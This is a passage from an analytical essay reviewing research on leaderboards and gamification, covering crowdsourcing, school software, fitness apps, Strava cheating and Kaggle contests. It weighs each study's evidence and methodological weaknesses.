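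| Game and offer to see another worker's answers | 2,499 | 129 | 8% | 2.0p |

Money was the most effective reward for getting people to stay, and points or a badge were about half as effective. Maddalena and colleagues say in their abstract that gamification reduces the amount of work, but they counted more work in every condition with game elements than in the matching condition without them.

The earlier Wordsmith study found a smaller gap between money and status. Feyisetan and colleagues made offers at random to people who were about to leave. The offer of a higher place on the global leaderboard persuaded 17 of 61 (28%) to label at least one more image, and the offer of five extra cents persuaded 16 of 48 (33%). With so few people, the true rates could easily be equal. Accepting an offer also took less commitment in this study, because labelling one extra image counted as success.

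Maddalena and colleagues scored accuracy against the known number of objects in each photograph. An exact count earned 1, and a count of seven cars when there were nine earned 0.71. Average accuracy was close to 0.7 in all eight conditions, so the game elements can't have changed it much.

After workers accepted an offer, accuracy fell, most of all when the reward was money. Those working for money also spent less time on each photograph than those working for other rewards. They may have been hurrying to collect a payment that did not depend on accuracy. However, workers who accepted an offer had also been counting objects for longer by then, and they may have differed from those who left. When quality is critical, Maddalena and colleagues recommend recruiting more people instead of persuading the same ones to continue.

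### Rewarding accurate labels

An organiser can make gaming the points system less rewarding by checking answers before awarding points. Wordsmith gave bonus points for keywords that matched known labels for an image, and it blocked duplicates and non-English words. But the game did not clearly produce better labels. In the first experiment, the overlap with known labels was higher in the game (52.5%) than in the ordinary job (42.9%). In the second, where workers had to label eleven images, the overlap was lower in all three versions of the game (41.2% to 47.1%) than in the ordinary job (48.4%).

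Agreement between workers rose in both experiments, but it seems to depend on how many keywords each image received. Dividing keywords by images gives about 6 per image in the ordinary jobs, where agreement was around 6%. The game produced 206 keywords per image and 38% agreement in the first experiment, and 16 to 22 keywords per image and 10% to 11% agreement in the second. Feyisetan and colleagues attribute the lower agreement in the second experiment to fewer people seeing the same image. The increase is therefore weak evidence that individual workers took more care.

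Matching known labels also rewards popular answers, which may not be the best. A player who types "dog" is more likely to earn the bonus than one who correctly names a rare breed. Wordsmith partly offset this by banning a growing number of common words as players reached higher levels. People who vote on AI models' answers can likewise favour pleasing answers over correct ones.

Jin, Carman and Xie found better evidence that a leaderboard can improve accuracy. They asked crowd workers to judge whether documents were relevant and gave them feedback on their performance as they worked. A leaderboard improved performance if the best workers also received a bonus, even when test questions were already screening out careless work. Money did not lead to worse work here, probably because workers had to perform well to earn it, whereas in Qrowdsmith they only had to finish.

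### What a short task can show

The experiments by Mekler and colleagues show that a leaderboard can raise output within minutes without a large fall in quality, much as badges on PeerWise raised the number of answers without lowering the share that was correct. But the experiments are a weak test of gaming, because the model of real work and gaming would predict little or no gaming when participants have so little to gain. A high place brought no money or reputation, and the vouchers went to five people drawn at random.

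Participants also had little time to discover that they could earn points by typing nonsense. Anyone who tried it would have seen their points rise immediately, but most people had no particular reason to try. They also couldn't learn the trick from other participants, whereas Duolingo users learned shortcuts after seeing rivals with implausibly high scores. A leaderboard that runs for months gives people time to discover such shortcuts and copy them.

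The effect on effort might not last. In the 2013 experiment, the number of tags per painting fell during the task in every version, though more slowly with levels or a leaderboard. The slower decline is encouraging, but a 22-minute task provides little evidence about whether people would still care about their rank a month later.

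## A school leaderboard that reduced effort

In September 2011, an educational software company added a leaderboard to its courses for American high schools to encourage students to do more. The number of correct answers fell by about a quarter. Bursztyn and Jensen studied the change as a natural experiment in *How Does Peer Pressure Affect Educational Investments?*, using the company's records of over 5,000 students in more than 100 schools.

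The students were taking remedial English and maths, which schools required of those who had done badly on a state test or failed the high school exit exam. They answered multiple-choice questions on a computer in class and could do more at home. For about a month, only the student saw whether an answer was right. On 20 September, without notice or explanation, the company introduced points and began showing the names of the top three scorers in each class, in each school and among all users of the course. Students could also look up their own rank.

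A correct answer earned 1,000 points on the first try, 325 on the second or third, and nothing after that. Wrong answers cost nothing, so students could climb by answering a lot of questions badly. Here is an example, assuming that each question has four options:

1. Carla works out ten answers in 20 minutes and gets them all right on the first try. She earns 10,000 points.
2. Dan clicks at random, never choosing the same option twice. He has a one in four chance of being right on the first try and a one in two chance of being right on the second or third, so he averages about 412 points per question.
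3. Dan passes Carla after 25 questions. At 15 seconds a question, he finishes 80 in the same 20 minutes and earns about 33,000 points.

Accuracy rankings of language models can reward guessing for a similar reason. Unlike Dan, the students as a whole attempted fewer questions after the change, and the share they got right rose slightly.

### Which students cut back

Bursztyn and Jensen divided each class into quarters by the number of correct answers each student had given in the month before the change. They then compared that month with the month after.

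| Group | Correct answers per day before | Change per day | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 4.81 | −1.93 | −40% |
| Second quarter | 3.47 | −1.25 | −36% |
| Third quarter | 2.43 | −0.54 | −22% |
| Bottom quarter | 1.27 | +0.17 | +14% |
| All students | 2.57 | −0.63 | −24% |

Students in the top quarter went from attempting roughly 7.6 questions a day to about 4.7. This drop accounts for over 90% of their fall in correct answers, as their accuracy fell by only two percentage points, from 63%.

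Bursztyn and Jensen conclude that strong students avoided the list because classmates might make fun of anyone named on it. The students who had been doing best had the most reason to expect to appear. Those in the second quarter may have worried too, since everyone started with zero points and a middling student could reach the top three once the leaders held back.

In the model of real work and gaming, these students put a negative weight on rank. The trainees in Zambia may have done the same, although there the weaker trainees lost the most.

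The company's records contain no exam results, so we don't know how much learning the students lost. Less practice probably did them some harm, since many were preparing for an exam they had already failed once.

### Other explanations for the fall

All the schools got the leaderboard on the same day, so there was no comparison group without it. Bursztyn and Jensen instead looked for signs that would distinguish avoidance from other causes.

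The results give little support to the idea that competition made strong students nervous. Nerves should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy barely changed. They should also have mattered less at home, where students could take their time and ask for help, but work at home fell in the same way as work at school.

Strong students might also have relaxed after finding out they were ahead. Bursztyn and Jensen think this unlikely but do not rule it out. These students' work dropped on the first day, before they had time to learn much from their rank.

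Regression to the mean is harder to dismiss. A student who happened to work unusually hard in early September would land in the top quarter, and their effort would then return to normal with or without a leaderboard. Bursztyn and Jensen reply that a month of results evens out most luck, and that a lucky streak would show up in accuracy rather than in the number of attempts. They also repeated the analysis for 218 later dates on which nothing had changed, and found no fall in the top quarter as large as the one after the leaderboard was introduced.

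These replies are weaker than they look. The data contain 95,342 daily records, or fewer than 20 per student over the two months, so the sorting relied on about ten days of work for a typical student. A student can have an unusually busy ten days, which would raise attempts without changing accuracy. The 218 tests kept the same top quarter, chosen from the results before 20 September. Regression to the mean would appear immediately after that sorting period, so tests at later dates would miss it. The tests do show that the ordinary ups and downs of a school year did not produce a fall of this size.

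Regression to the mean cannot explain the 24% fall among all students, because unusually good and bad months cancel out across the whole group. Something else that affected everyone in late September, such as fading enthusiasm at the start of the school year, could explain it, but the results remained when Bursztyn and Jensen allowed for trends over time. So effort probably did fall, but it is less certain that the strongest students' reaction exceeded the others' by as much as the table suggests.

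The company also introduced points and names at the same time. Some students may have lost interest because the course now awarded points, much as motivation fell in Hanus and Fox's gamified class.

### Hiding effort and hiding low ability

Bursztyn and Jensen ran a randomised trial to test whether classmates' opinions can put students off studying. They offered a free online course for the SAT, a college admission test, to 825 students at four high schools in a poor part of Los Angeles. Some sign-up forms promised to keep the student's decision private from everyone, "including" the other students in the room. The other forms were identical except that they said "except" instead of "including".

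In ordinary classes, 72% signed up when the form promised privacy from classmates and 61% when it did not. In honours classes, which attract more ambitious students, the figures were 92% and 93%.

Many students took both ordinary and honours classes, and their answers depended on which class they were in when they received the offer. Among these students, the public form lowered sign-up by about 15 percentage points in ordinary classes and raised it by about 8 in honours classes, although the rise was only marginally significant. A general dislike of publicity would have lowered sign-up in both. The trial makes the avoidance explanation more plausible, but it involved no ranking, so it does not prove that avoidance caused the fall in 2011.

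Students might hide their studying because they fear that classmates will think they are no fun, or because they fear that a poor result will make them look unintelligent. Bursztyn, Egorov and Jensen (2019), in *Cool to be Smart or Smart to be Cool?*, used a lottery to separate these fears. They offered 511 students at three other Los Angeles schools a chance to win an SAT preparation package that included a practice test. The chance of winning was 25% on some sign-up forms and 75% on others. On the public forms, classmates would learn who had signed up and what the winners scored on the practice test.

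A student who fears looking too keen will look keen just by signing up, so a better chance of winning makes signing up more worthwhile. A student who fears looking unintelligent has their test score exposed only if they win, so they find signing up more attractive when the chance of winning is smaller.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that students would mainly fear looking keen at a lower-achieving school and looking unintelligent at two higher-achieving ones. The table shows the share of students who signed up.

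| | Private, 25% chance | Private, 75% chance | Public, 25% chance | Public, 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-achieving school | 80% | 78% | 44% | 62% |
| Higher-achieving schools | 81% | 80% | 66% | 40% |

Both predictions held. Making the form public reduced sign-up by about the same amount in the two kinds of school, from around 80% to 53% on average, but the odds of winning had opposite effects in the two. In the higher-achieving schools, students with below-average grades reacted most. When the form was public, 67% of them signed up if the chance of winning was small, but only 22% if it was large.

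Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that where students want to seem clever, a school could post a leaderboard of books read or extra assignments completed, while keeping grades private. Where visible effort makes students less popular, the researchers advise keeping effort as private as possible. The 2011 leaderboard heavily rewarded the amount of work students did, in schools with more poverty than others in the state, so it may have publicized the effort its students wanted to hide. However, the researchers' advice rests on only one lower-achieving school, and they could not tell whether students there looked down on hard work, good results or ability itself.

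A school can also show students their ranks privately. *Rank Incentives and Social Learning* (Dobrescu, Faravelli and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in a university economics course with more than 1,000 students. Whenever their rank on an online assignment changed, some students saw their own new rank for one minute. They scored an average of 0.21 standard deviations higher in supervised exams than students who saw no rank. The ranking therefore improved a measure of quality that students could not raise by clicking through exercises.

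The scoring rule also penalized guessing by multiplying the share of exercises completed by the share of attempts that were correct. A student who completed every exercise with 30% of attempts correct would score 0.30, while one who completed half with 80% correct would score 0.40.

Students who saw their rank spent no more time on the assignment. Those who used the course discussion boards posted about 53% more often, and Dobrescu and colleagues suggest that they learned from one another. The researchers also tested three variations, such as always showing the rank or showing it only when it rose, but only the main version clearly improved both grades and discussion. Keeping ranks private is not enough to make them beneficial, since private ranks had lowered exam scores in Zambia and participation on a Chinese MOOC platform.

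### Choosing whom to rank people against

An organiser can also change what a rank means by choosing who else is on the list. *Performance Effects of Setting a High Reference Point for Peer-Performance Comparison* (Eyring and Narayanan, 2018) describes a field experiment that varied whether online students compared themselves with the median or with the top quarter. The higher standard improved performance among students between the two levels and worsened it among those below the median.

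In *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities*, Chen, Harper and colleagues (2009) told members of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, how many films the median user had rated. Members below the median then increased their monthly ratings by 530%, and those above it cut theirs by 62%. Such changes can reduce the total number of ratings. If one member goes from 1 rating a month to about 6 and another from 100 to 38, the site receives fewer than half as many ratings as before. Some highly active walkers likewise reduced their steps after a fitness app ranked them.

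*How do one's peers on a leaderboard affect oneself?* (Leung, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Minnesota, describes a later experiment with leaderboards on the same site. Leung divided about 1,700 users into groups of 10, 20 or 50 and showed each user a leaderboard of their own group, with invented names for everyone else. Users earned one point for each rating or tag (a short description of a film), or three if the film had few ratings. Among users who had been equally active beforehand, chance determined how active their rivals were.

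In groups of 10, busier rivals raised contributions and a wider spread of scores lowered them. Both effects were reversed in groups of 50. Leung suggests that people compare themselves with the leader in small groups and with those ranked near them in large ones. In a survey after the experiment, which only 30% of users answered, 66% of respondents in groups of 10 said they compared themselves with the top user, against 22% in groups of 50.

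The directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes. According to the estimates, raising the average score of a group of 50 by one point cuts each user's contributions over four weeks by about six points, from an average of roughly 49. At that rate, a rise of about eight points would stop people contributing altogether. There were only 12 groups of 50, so a few unusual groups could have influenced the result.

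Random tie-breaking, which Gill and colleagues also used, gives cleaner evidence about the effect of rank itself. Among users in second to tenth place, those who lost a tie contributed 10% more over the next day than those who won it. From eleventh place down, losing a tie reduced contributions by 8%. Users near the top tried harder after losing a tie, whereas the strong students in the remedial courses appeared to avoid the top. MovieLens users had little reason to fear ranking first, because the other members were strangers who did not see their real names.

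All the users in this experiment had a leaderboard, so the experiment can't show how much they would have contributed without one. Total contributions were 22% higher in the two weeks after the leaderboards appeared than in the two weeks before. Leung thinks this increase understates the effect, because users may have been tiring of the campaign. But the email announcing the leaderboards may have been enough to bring some people back.

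The increase came from tags, while the number of ratings fell slightly. Leung checked 300 tags and found about a dozen questionable ones, only one of which was obviously wrong. This is reassuring about the tags, but Leung did not report how many were questionable before the leaderboards. Ratings are harder to check because a user can rate a film without having seen it.

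## Step-count leaderboards in fitness apps

A wristband or phone can count someone's steps all day for months, so researchers can follow walkers far more closely than online learners. Hydari, Adjerid and Striegel (2022), in *Health Wearables, Gamification, and Healthful Activity*, used records from October 2015 to September 2017 for 516 undergraduates at an American university. All had a Fitbit, a wristband that records steps and heart rate, and about half joined a leaderboard on its app.

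A Fitbit leaderboard lists people who have agreed to see each other's totals and ranks them by their steps over the past seven days. The students' leaderboards had an average of 2.3 other active people. Hydari and colleagues estimate that joining a leaderboard added 370 steps a day, or 3.5%. The table divides the students by how much they walked before joining. The last column gives a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors.

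| Students | Change in steps per day | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +1,365 | 390 to 2,340 |
| Middle half | +859 | 440 to 1,280 |
| Most active quarter | −631 | −1,200 to −60 |
| All students | +370 | 40 to 700 |

The most active quarter therefore walked less after joining, like the strong students who cut back when a school leaderboard appeared. These walkers had started at about 13,000 steps a day, so they remained very active. The least active quarter, whom Hydari and colleagues call "sedentary", were students who already walked about 8,000 steps a day, well above the starting average of about 6,200 among overweight office workers in a later trial.

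### Students who chose to join

Students chose whether and when to join. Someone who has just resolved to get fit might join a leaderboard and walk more in the same week, even if the leaderboard has no effect.

Hydari and colleagues dealt with this mainly by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a student goes from 9,000 steps a day to 9,800 after joining a leaderboard, while students without one go from 9,500 to 9,900 over the same weeks. The estimated effect is 800 minus 400, or 400 steps. Lasting differences between the students cancel out, and so does anything that affects everyone, such as exams or bad weather. The researchers also allowed each student's activity to follow its own upward or downward trend.

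This leaves the possibility of a burst of motivation just as a student joins. Hydari and colleagues looked for one in several ways:

- They gave more weight to students who resembled the other group in their survey answers. The estimate barely changed, at 343 steps.
- They pretended that students had joined four weeks before they really did. The false joining date had an estimated effect of −4 steps.
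- They looked at leaderboards on which nobody else was active, and found no effect on steps.
- They compared students who had probably started their leaderboard with the other joiners, and found no significant difference.

The inactive leaderboards are useful evidence because the students on them had also chosen to connect with someone. If a burst of motivation explained the extra steps, it should have appeared in this group too. The test using a false joining date is weaker. Its margin of error is about 510 steps either way, so it could easily have missed a burst as large as the effect Hydari and colleagues report.

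Regression to the mean could also explain part of the contrast between active and inactive students, as it could in the school study. Records covering many weeks even out a few busy days, but not a whole season on a sports team. Flat trends before joining don't rule it out either, because the fall would come after the period the researchers used to sort the students. The average gain of 370 steps is less vulnerable to this problem.

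### Rank and the number of rivals

The size of the leaderboard made a large difference to the most active walkers. It should have made little difference if regression to the mean were the only cause. The table gives the estimated change in their daily steps, calculated from Hydari and colleagues' model.

| Place in the previous week | One other active user | Three others | Six others |
|---|---|---|---|
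| Not first | −1,010 | −590 | +40 |
| First | −600 | +120 | +1,190 |

Hydari and colleagues suggest that people judge how much walking is normal by the others on the leaderboard. A student who walks 13,000 steps and is paired with a friend who walks 7,000 learns that walking much less is also normal. A longer list is more likely to include someone who walks as much as the student does.

The least active students gained about 1,230 steps a day even when they shared a leaderboard with only one other person and did not come first. They also gained about 530 steps when they ranked between two people whose totals were too far from their own for anyone to change places, while the most active students showed no clear change in that position. The least active students may have been responding more to the example of others, or to knowing that a friend could see their total, than to the competition.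 Their gains peaked on leaderboards with about five other users, compared with about ten for the most active students, although few leaderboards in the data were that long.

The effect of coming first is harder to trust. Students who had come first walked 578 more steps a day in the following week, but a student having an active month is likely to come first one week and walk a lot the next. Gill and colleagues and Leung separated the effect of rank from people's existing level of effort by breaking ties at random, which Fitbit did not do.

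### Week-long walking contests

Other apps hold contests with a fixed end. *How Gamification Affects Physical Activity* (Shameli, Althoff and colleagues, 2017) analysed 2,432 seven-day contests on Argus, a phone app where users compete to take the most steps. Each contest had at least three participants, and 3,637 people took part over ten months. Participants averaged 6,164 steps a day outside contests and more than 7,500 during them, an increase of 23%.

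The least active users gained the most, roughly doubling their steps to 4,700 a day. Those who normally walked more than 10,000 steps a day gained about 1,000, or 9%. Unlike on Fitbit, the most active users did not cut back. This may be because a week-long contest appeals to people who want to compete, whereas a Fitbit user may accept a friend's invitation without much interest in winning.

The paper gives winners' increase in steps as 40% to 60% in its introduction but 25% in its detailed results. In those results, people in second place increased their steps by 13% and those in second-to-last place by 10%, while those in last place walked 4% less.

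The average of these four results is 11%, about half the headline figure of 23%. The 23% compares contest days with all other days, while the results by place compare the contest with the week before it. The 23% would be too high if users entered contests when they were already walking more than usual. The 11% would be too low if some users had spent the previous week in another contest. The average user entered nearly three contests in the ten months, so both are possible.

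The increase in winners' step counts is a poor measure of a contest's effect. Suppose four users each average 7,000 steps a day, but their counts vary from week to week. The user having the best week will win and appear to have responded strongly to the contest, while the one having the worst week will come last and appear discouraged, even if the contest had no effect on anyone.

Argus users may also have carried their phones more often during contests. A phone left on a desk doesn't count its owner's steps, so some of the recorded increase may be steps that people would have taken anyway without their phones. Shameli and colleagues report no check for this. Hydari and colleagues checked for a similar problem and found no significant change in how long students wore their Fitbits.

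Shameli and colleagues do not report how much people walked after a contest ended. They say only that increases of this size would improve health if people kept them up.

### Competition, teamwork and support

In the STEP UP trial, researchers randomly assigned 602 overweight or obese adults to a control group or one of three games. They ran the games for 24 weeks and recorded steps for another 12 weeks after they ended. The main results are in *Effectiveness of Behaviorally Designed Gamification Interventions With Social Incentives* (2019). All the participants worked for the consulting firm Deloitte, according to Chen, Changolkar and colleagues (2020) in *Association between behavioral phenotypes and response to a physical activity intervention*.

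Everyone received a wearable step counter, which was all the control group had. The other participants signed a pledge to try for a daily step goal. They started each week with 70 points and lost 10 for each day they missed the goal, as Healio's *Gamification may improve effectiveness of weight loss interventions* (2019) explains. They could also move up or down through five levels. The three games differed in their social side, which Today's Dietitian's *Gamification of Wearables Can Boost Exercise Frequency* describes:

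- In the support game, a person whom the participant had chosen received a weekly report on whether they had met their goals.
- In the collaboration game, participants formed teams of three. Each day the game picked one member at random, and the team kept its points only if that person had met the previous day's goal.
- In the competition game, groups of three received a weekly email with a leaderboard.

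The table shows how many more steps a day each group gained than the control group. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Game | During the game | In the 12 weeks after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 920 | 569 | 62% |
| Support | 689 | 428 | 62% |
| Collaboration | 637 | 126 | 20% |

All three games clearly raised the number of steps while they lasted. The trial is weaker evidence about the leaderboard itself, because no group had the points and levels without a social element. Competition raised steps by 231 more than support and 283 more than collaboration. With about 150 people in each group, the margin of error on these differences is roughly 400 steps, so having a friend receive a weekly report may have worked just as well as competing against two rivals.

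The researchers conclude that only the competition group remained significantly more active than the control group after the game. This is weak evidence that competition had a more lasting effect than support. The support group's advantage over the control group had a p-value of 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers used a stricter threshold because they were making three comparisons. The competition and support groups kept the same share of their gains, and the 141-step gap between them is well within the margin of error. The effect of collaboration may have faded more because participants no longer had teammates who would lose points if they were inactive.

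Chen and colleagues later sorted the participants into three types by personality, habits and earlier activity. Among the 328 they called extroverted and motivated, only competition had a significant effect during the game, adding 945 steps a day. After the game ended, the advantage fell to 266 steps and was no longer significant. None of the games had a significant effect on the 153 people with less motivation and riskier health habits.

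The lasting gains came from the 121 less active and less social participants. In this group, competition added 1,179 steps a day during the game and 941 afterwards. But support and collaboration did about equally well, adding 1,006 and 1,044 steps a day after the game. These participants seem to have benefited from whichever game they played, and only 29 of them had a leaderboard.

The 29 people with a leaderboard went from 5,624 steps a day before the trial to 6,693 during the game and 6,024 after it, 400 more than they started with. The matching control group fell by about 550 steps over the same period, so more than half of the leaderboard group's lasting advantage came from avoiding that decline. Without a control group, the researchers would have missed that part of the benefit.

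### How long the gains last

Studies of other fitness games suggest that most of the benefit fades after the game ends. The meta-analysis *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Gamification on Physical Activity* found that games added an average of 1,421 steps a day while they ran. Between 12 and 24 weeks after they ended, the effect on physical activity was 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.26. A second version of the analysis gave 0.15, which was statistically significant but still small. In *Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity*, a trial with 180 American veterans, steps also fell back after a 20-week game with points, a supporter and, for some participants, money.

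Step counts rise on average during a game, but results differ widely between studies. *The Effects of mHealth-Based Gamification Interventions on Participation in Physical Activity*, a systematic review, counted 16 studies that compared steps with and without a game. Eight found more steps with the game, seven found no difference, and one found an increase too small to be significant. In *The Impact of a Gamified Intervention on Daily Steps in Real-Life Conditions* (2024), Mazéas, Forestier and colleagues still described the results for such programmes as mixed and unconfirmed in everyday use.

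These reviews cover points, badges, teams and other features, so they provide little evidence about leaderboards in particular. *Effectiveness of gamified team competition as mHealth intervention for medical interns* provides more direct evidence because it compared team competition with no competition. Among 1,779 interns, competition added 106 steps a day, about a ninth of what the whole competition game added in STEP UP. Newly qualified doctors may have little time for walks, which could explain part of the difference. The estimated benefit also shrank by 14.5 steps with each week of the study. At that rate, a gain of 106 steps would disappear in about seven weeks, although the decline could be due to chance.

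### What the extra steps are worth

A step count is meant to indicate health, but it doesn't measure how hard people exercise. Two people can each record 8,000 steps, one by running and the other by walking around a shop all day. Hydari and colleagues had minute-by-minute heart rates, which might have shown whether the students were exercising harder, but used them only to check that the students were wearing their Fitbits.

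Extra exercise could also displace something else that matters for health, such as sleep. The trial with interns measured sleep and found that competition had no significant effect on the average night, but the effect became less favourable by about two minutes a night with each further week. This trend would be worth tracking in a longer study, particularly for people who are already short of sleep.

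Hydari and colleagues expect that the students became healthier on average because they walked more, but they did not measure weight or any other health outcome. *Effect of Behaviorally Designed Gamification With Social Incentives on Lifestyle Modification* (Patel, Small and colleagues, 2021) reports a year-long trial that measured health outcomes in 361 overweight or obese adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes. The games resembled those in STEP UP but added targets for weight and blood sugar.

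Participants in the competition game walked 606 more steps a day than the control group. Their weight and blood sugar improved, but no more than in the control group, which had the same step counter, scales, and advice on diet and exercise.

The extra walking may have been too little to affect weight. At about 2,000 steps to the mile, 606 steps is about a third of a mile, or a six-minute walk. Patel and colleagues also designed the trial to detect a difference of about six pounds, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

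The leaderboard in this trial ranked participants by points rather than steps, and they lost points only on days when they failed to weigh themselves. Someone could therefore come first by weighing themselves every day without ever going for a walk. The game still gave people a reason to walk, because the leaderboard displayed each person's level, and reaching a higher level required meeting the step and weight goals. But the result is poor evidence about how a ranking by steps would affect people with diabetes.

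### Steps and rides that never happened

A leaderboard can also be wrong because an activity did not happen as recorded. The largest published figures come from Strava, an app that ranks runners and cyclists by their fastest times over particular stretches of road. In May 2025, Strava announced that it had removed 4.45 million activities that users had recorded in vehicles or filed under the wrong sport (press release, *Strava Unveils Suite of New Subscriber Features*, Endurance Sportswire, 2025).

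In a second clean-up, Strava removed 2.3 million rides on electric bikes and 1.6 million activities recorded in vehicles, as Cycling Weekly's *Strava removes 2.3 million rides from leaderboards in clampdown on cheats* reports. This restored 293,000 people to the top ten of a leaderboard. The clean-up ended in late January 2026, according to the5krunner's *Strava Deliberately Removes 4 Million Activities from Leaderboards* (2026).

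The first clean-up checked the top ten places on each leaderboard. The second went through the top 100 on ride leaderboards, so it would have found many old records that the first had missed. The second clean-up therefore does not mean that cheating had continued on the same scale.

Singletracks' *Strava says e-bike cheating reports are down 85% thanks to machine learning* points out that many false rides are accidents. A cyclist may choose the wrong setting or forget to stop recording before driving home. These mistakes affect other users just as cheating does, because one drive along a popular road can push every honest cyclist down a place. Strava had more than 150 million users in 2025, so the 293,000 people whose ranks it restored were a tiny share. But they were near the top, where rank is most likely to matter.

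Strava's automatic checks seem to help. After the company introduced a filter in February 2025, users flagged 72% fewer activities as "in a vehicle", according to BikeRadar's *Strava deletes 2.3m electric bike activities to clean up ride-segment leaderboards* (2026). However, users report only what they notice, and an electric bike that makes someone slightly faster than a fit cyclist is harder to spot than a car journey at motorway speed.

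Step leaderboards are less open than speed rankings to false records from driving, because driving adds few steps. Users can still inflate their counts by shaking a wrist or attaching the counter to a dog. In the Fitbit study, a counter on a dog would probably have lost the heart-rate signal, and Hydari and colleagues would have recorded less wear time after students joined a leaderboard. They found no such drop. A student who sat shaking an arm would have passed this check but had little to gain, since the study's $20 payments depended on wearing the Fitbit and uploading the data, not on step count.

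## Kaggle contests with and without a public leaderboard

Fitness apps have to guess which records are false. Kaggle, a website that has run machine-learning contests since 2010, can check every entry against the right answers. A company or public body posts a prediction problem and offers a prize, and contestants write programs that learn patterns from past data to solve it. A contest works like this:

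1. Kaggle publishes training data, in which every record includes the answer. For example, each record might hold a patient's medical history and the number of days the patient spent in hospital the following year.
2. It also publishes test records without the answers.
3. Contestants submit a prediction for every test record. They can submit again as often as the contest's limits allow.
4. Kaggle marks the predictions for one part of the test records and shows the result, the public score, on a live leaderboard.
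5. After the deadline, Kaggle ranks everyone by their score on the rest of the test records. This private score decides who wins.

Contestants don't know which test records count toward the public score and which toward the private score. In the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year contest with $500,000 in prize money, the public score used 30% of the test records and the private score used the other 70%.

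The number of submissions is a rough measure of effort, the public score is the ranked metric, and the private score measures quality. The private score covers only accuracy on data of the same kind, so a program can win and still be too slow or complicated for the sponsor to use. But gaming the public score is pointless for anyone who wants the prize, because a contestant who raises only that score will drop down the list when Kaggle reveals the private scores.

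Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 Kaggle contests that averaged 894 teams and about $30,500 in prize money. The correlation between public and private scores was 0.99 across all submissions, including very poor ones, so it is weak evidence that the two scores rank the top teams in the same order. The winner was first on the public leaderboard in 29 of the 57 contests and in the top three in 45, but one winner was in 54th place.

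### Estimating what would happen without a leaderboard

Every Kaggle contest in these data had a public leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall could not directly compare contests with and without one. Instead, they built a mathematical model of contestants' decisions, fitted it to each contest's records, and used it to calculate what would have happened if contestants had seen only their own scores.

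In the model, a contestant who has just finished a submission either starts another or quits. Another submission is worthwhile if it raises the expected prize money by more than the work costs. With a leaderboard, the contestant can judge this from rivals' scores. Without one, the contestant has to guess how well rivals will do, and does best to keep submitting until their own score passes a threshold.

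Lemus and Marshall inferred the cost of a submission from the points at which teams gave up. They used only the top-scoring quarter of teams, since many others may have been taking part for fun or practice. The estimated cost averaged $171 per submission.

According to the model, the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. The published standard errors imply a likely range of about 4% to 47% for submissions and 0.3% to 3% for the best score, so the direction of both effects is fairly clear, but their size is uncertain.

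The extra submissions came from the stronger teams. Without a leaderboard, a strong team may stop at a score that seems good enough because it doesn't know a rival has already beaten it. A leaderboard shows the team that it is behind, so it carries on. A weak team may see from the leaderboard that it has almost no chance and stop. The model estimates that weaker teams made fewer submissions with a leaderboard, but that result could be due to chance.

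The contest records show a similar split. When someone raised the top public score by at least 0.01, the total number of submissions fell by about 2% soon afterwards, but teams that finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more. This contrast may exaggerate the difference in how teams react, because submitting more helps a team finish in the top ten.

*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) found the same pattern in 755 programming contests on another site, TopCoder. Most contestants did worse when they had more rivals, while the most skilled did better. The site assigned contestants at random to contests of different sizes, which strengthens the evidence. The study compared different numbers of rivals rather than contests with and without a leaderboard, but adding rivals and adding a leaderboard can both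 make a win look less likely to an average contestant and give a strong one a reason to work harder.

In about a fifth of the 57 Kaggle contests, the model predicts a lower best score with a leaderboard. Leaderboards did more for the number of submissions in two kinds of contest:

- **Costly submissions.** Where each submission costs a lot relative to the prize, contestants without a leaderboard tend to stop early to avoid wasting work. Knowing their position is worth more to them.
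- **Variable scores among strong teams.** Where a strong team's next attempt may turn out much better or worse than its last, the lead changes hands often, and a team that has fallen behind still has good reason to try again.

The model treats each submission as a new draw from the same range of scores, so it leaves out anything contestants learn from feedback. It also assumes a fixed relationship between public and private scores, so it cannot show whether repeated submissions make the public score less trustworthy.

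### A trial with 44 student contests

Lemus and Marshall also ran a randomised trial that did not depend on the model. They recruited 220 students at the University of Illinois and randomly assigned them to 44 Kaggle contests of five people each. Half the contests had a public leaderboard. The task was to fill in missing values of a mathematical function, and students could submit up to ten sets of predictions a day for ten days. The winner of each contest received a $50 gift card.

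Contests with a leaderboard received about 32 more submissions than those without one, and their best score was 0.057 higher, which is 30% of the average best score. The table shows the figures these differences imply for each group.

| Average per contest | With leaderboard | Without leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Students who submitted anything | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Submissions | about 39 | about 8 |
| Best score | about 0.22 | about 0.16 |

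Slightly more students took part in the leaderboard contests, but the difference could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for this difference, Lemus and Marshall still found about 27 more submissions and a best score 0.045 higher with a leaderboard.

However, students in the contests without a leaderboard received no feedback, not even their own scores. A student who submits a second set of predictions without learning whether it beat the first has little reason to submit a third. The trial therefore combines the effect of knowing one's rank with the effect of knowing one's own score, and the second effect may account for most of the result.

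The model compares contests that show rivals' scores with contests that don't, and everyone sees their own score in both. It estimates that the leaderboard raises submissions by 21%, whereas submissions in the trial rose about fivefold. Much of the rise in the trial may therefore have come from students seeing their own scores. This comparison is only suggestive, because the students' contests were also smaller, shorter and easier than the real ones. A third group of contests that showed students only their own scores would have settled the question.

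### A laboratory contest in which everyone saw their own score

Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2019), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Innovation Contests*, made the comparison that the Kaggle trial lacked. In their experiment, 96 students at Purdue University played a search game in pairs, with these rules:

1. Each player starts with $10.
2. In each of ten periods, a player can pay $1 to draw a random number, which represents the quality of a new invention. The average draw is 8, but much higher numbers sometimes come up.
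3. A player's score is their highest draw so far.
4. After the tenth period, the player with the higher score wins $10. Both players keep whatever they haven't spent.

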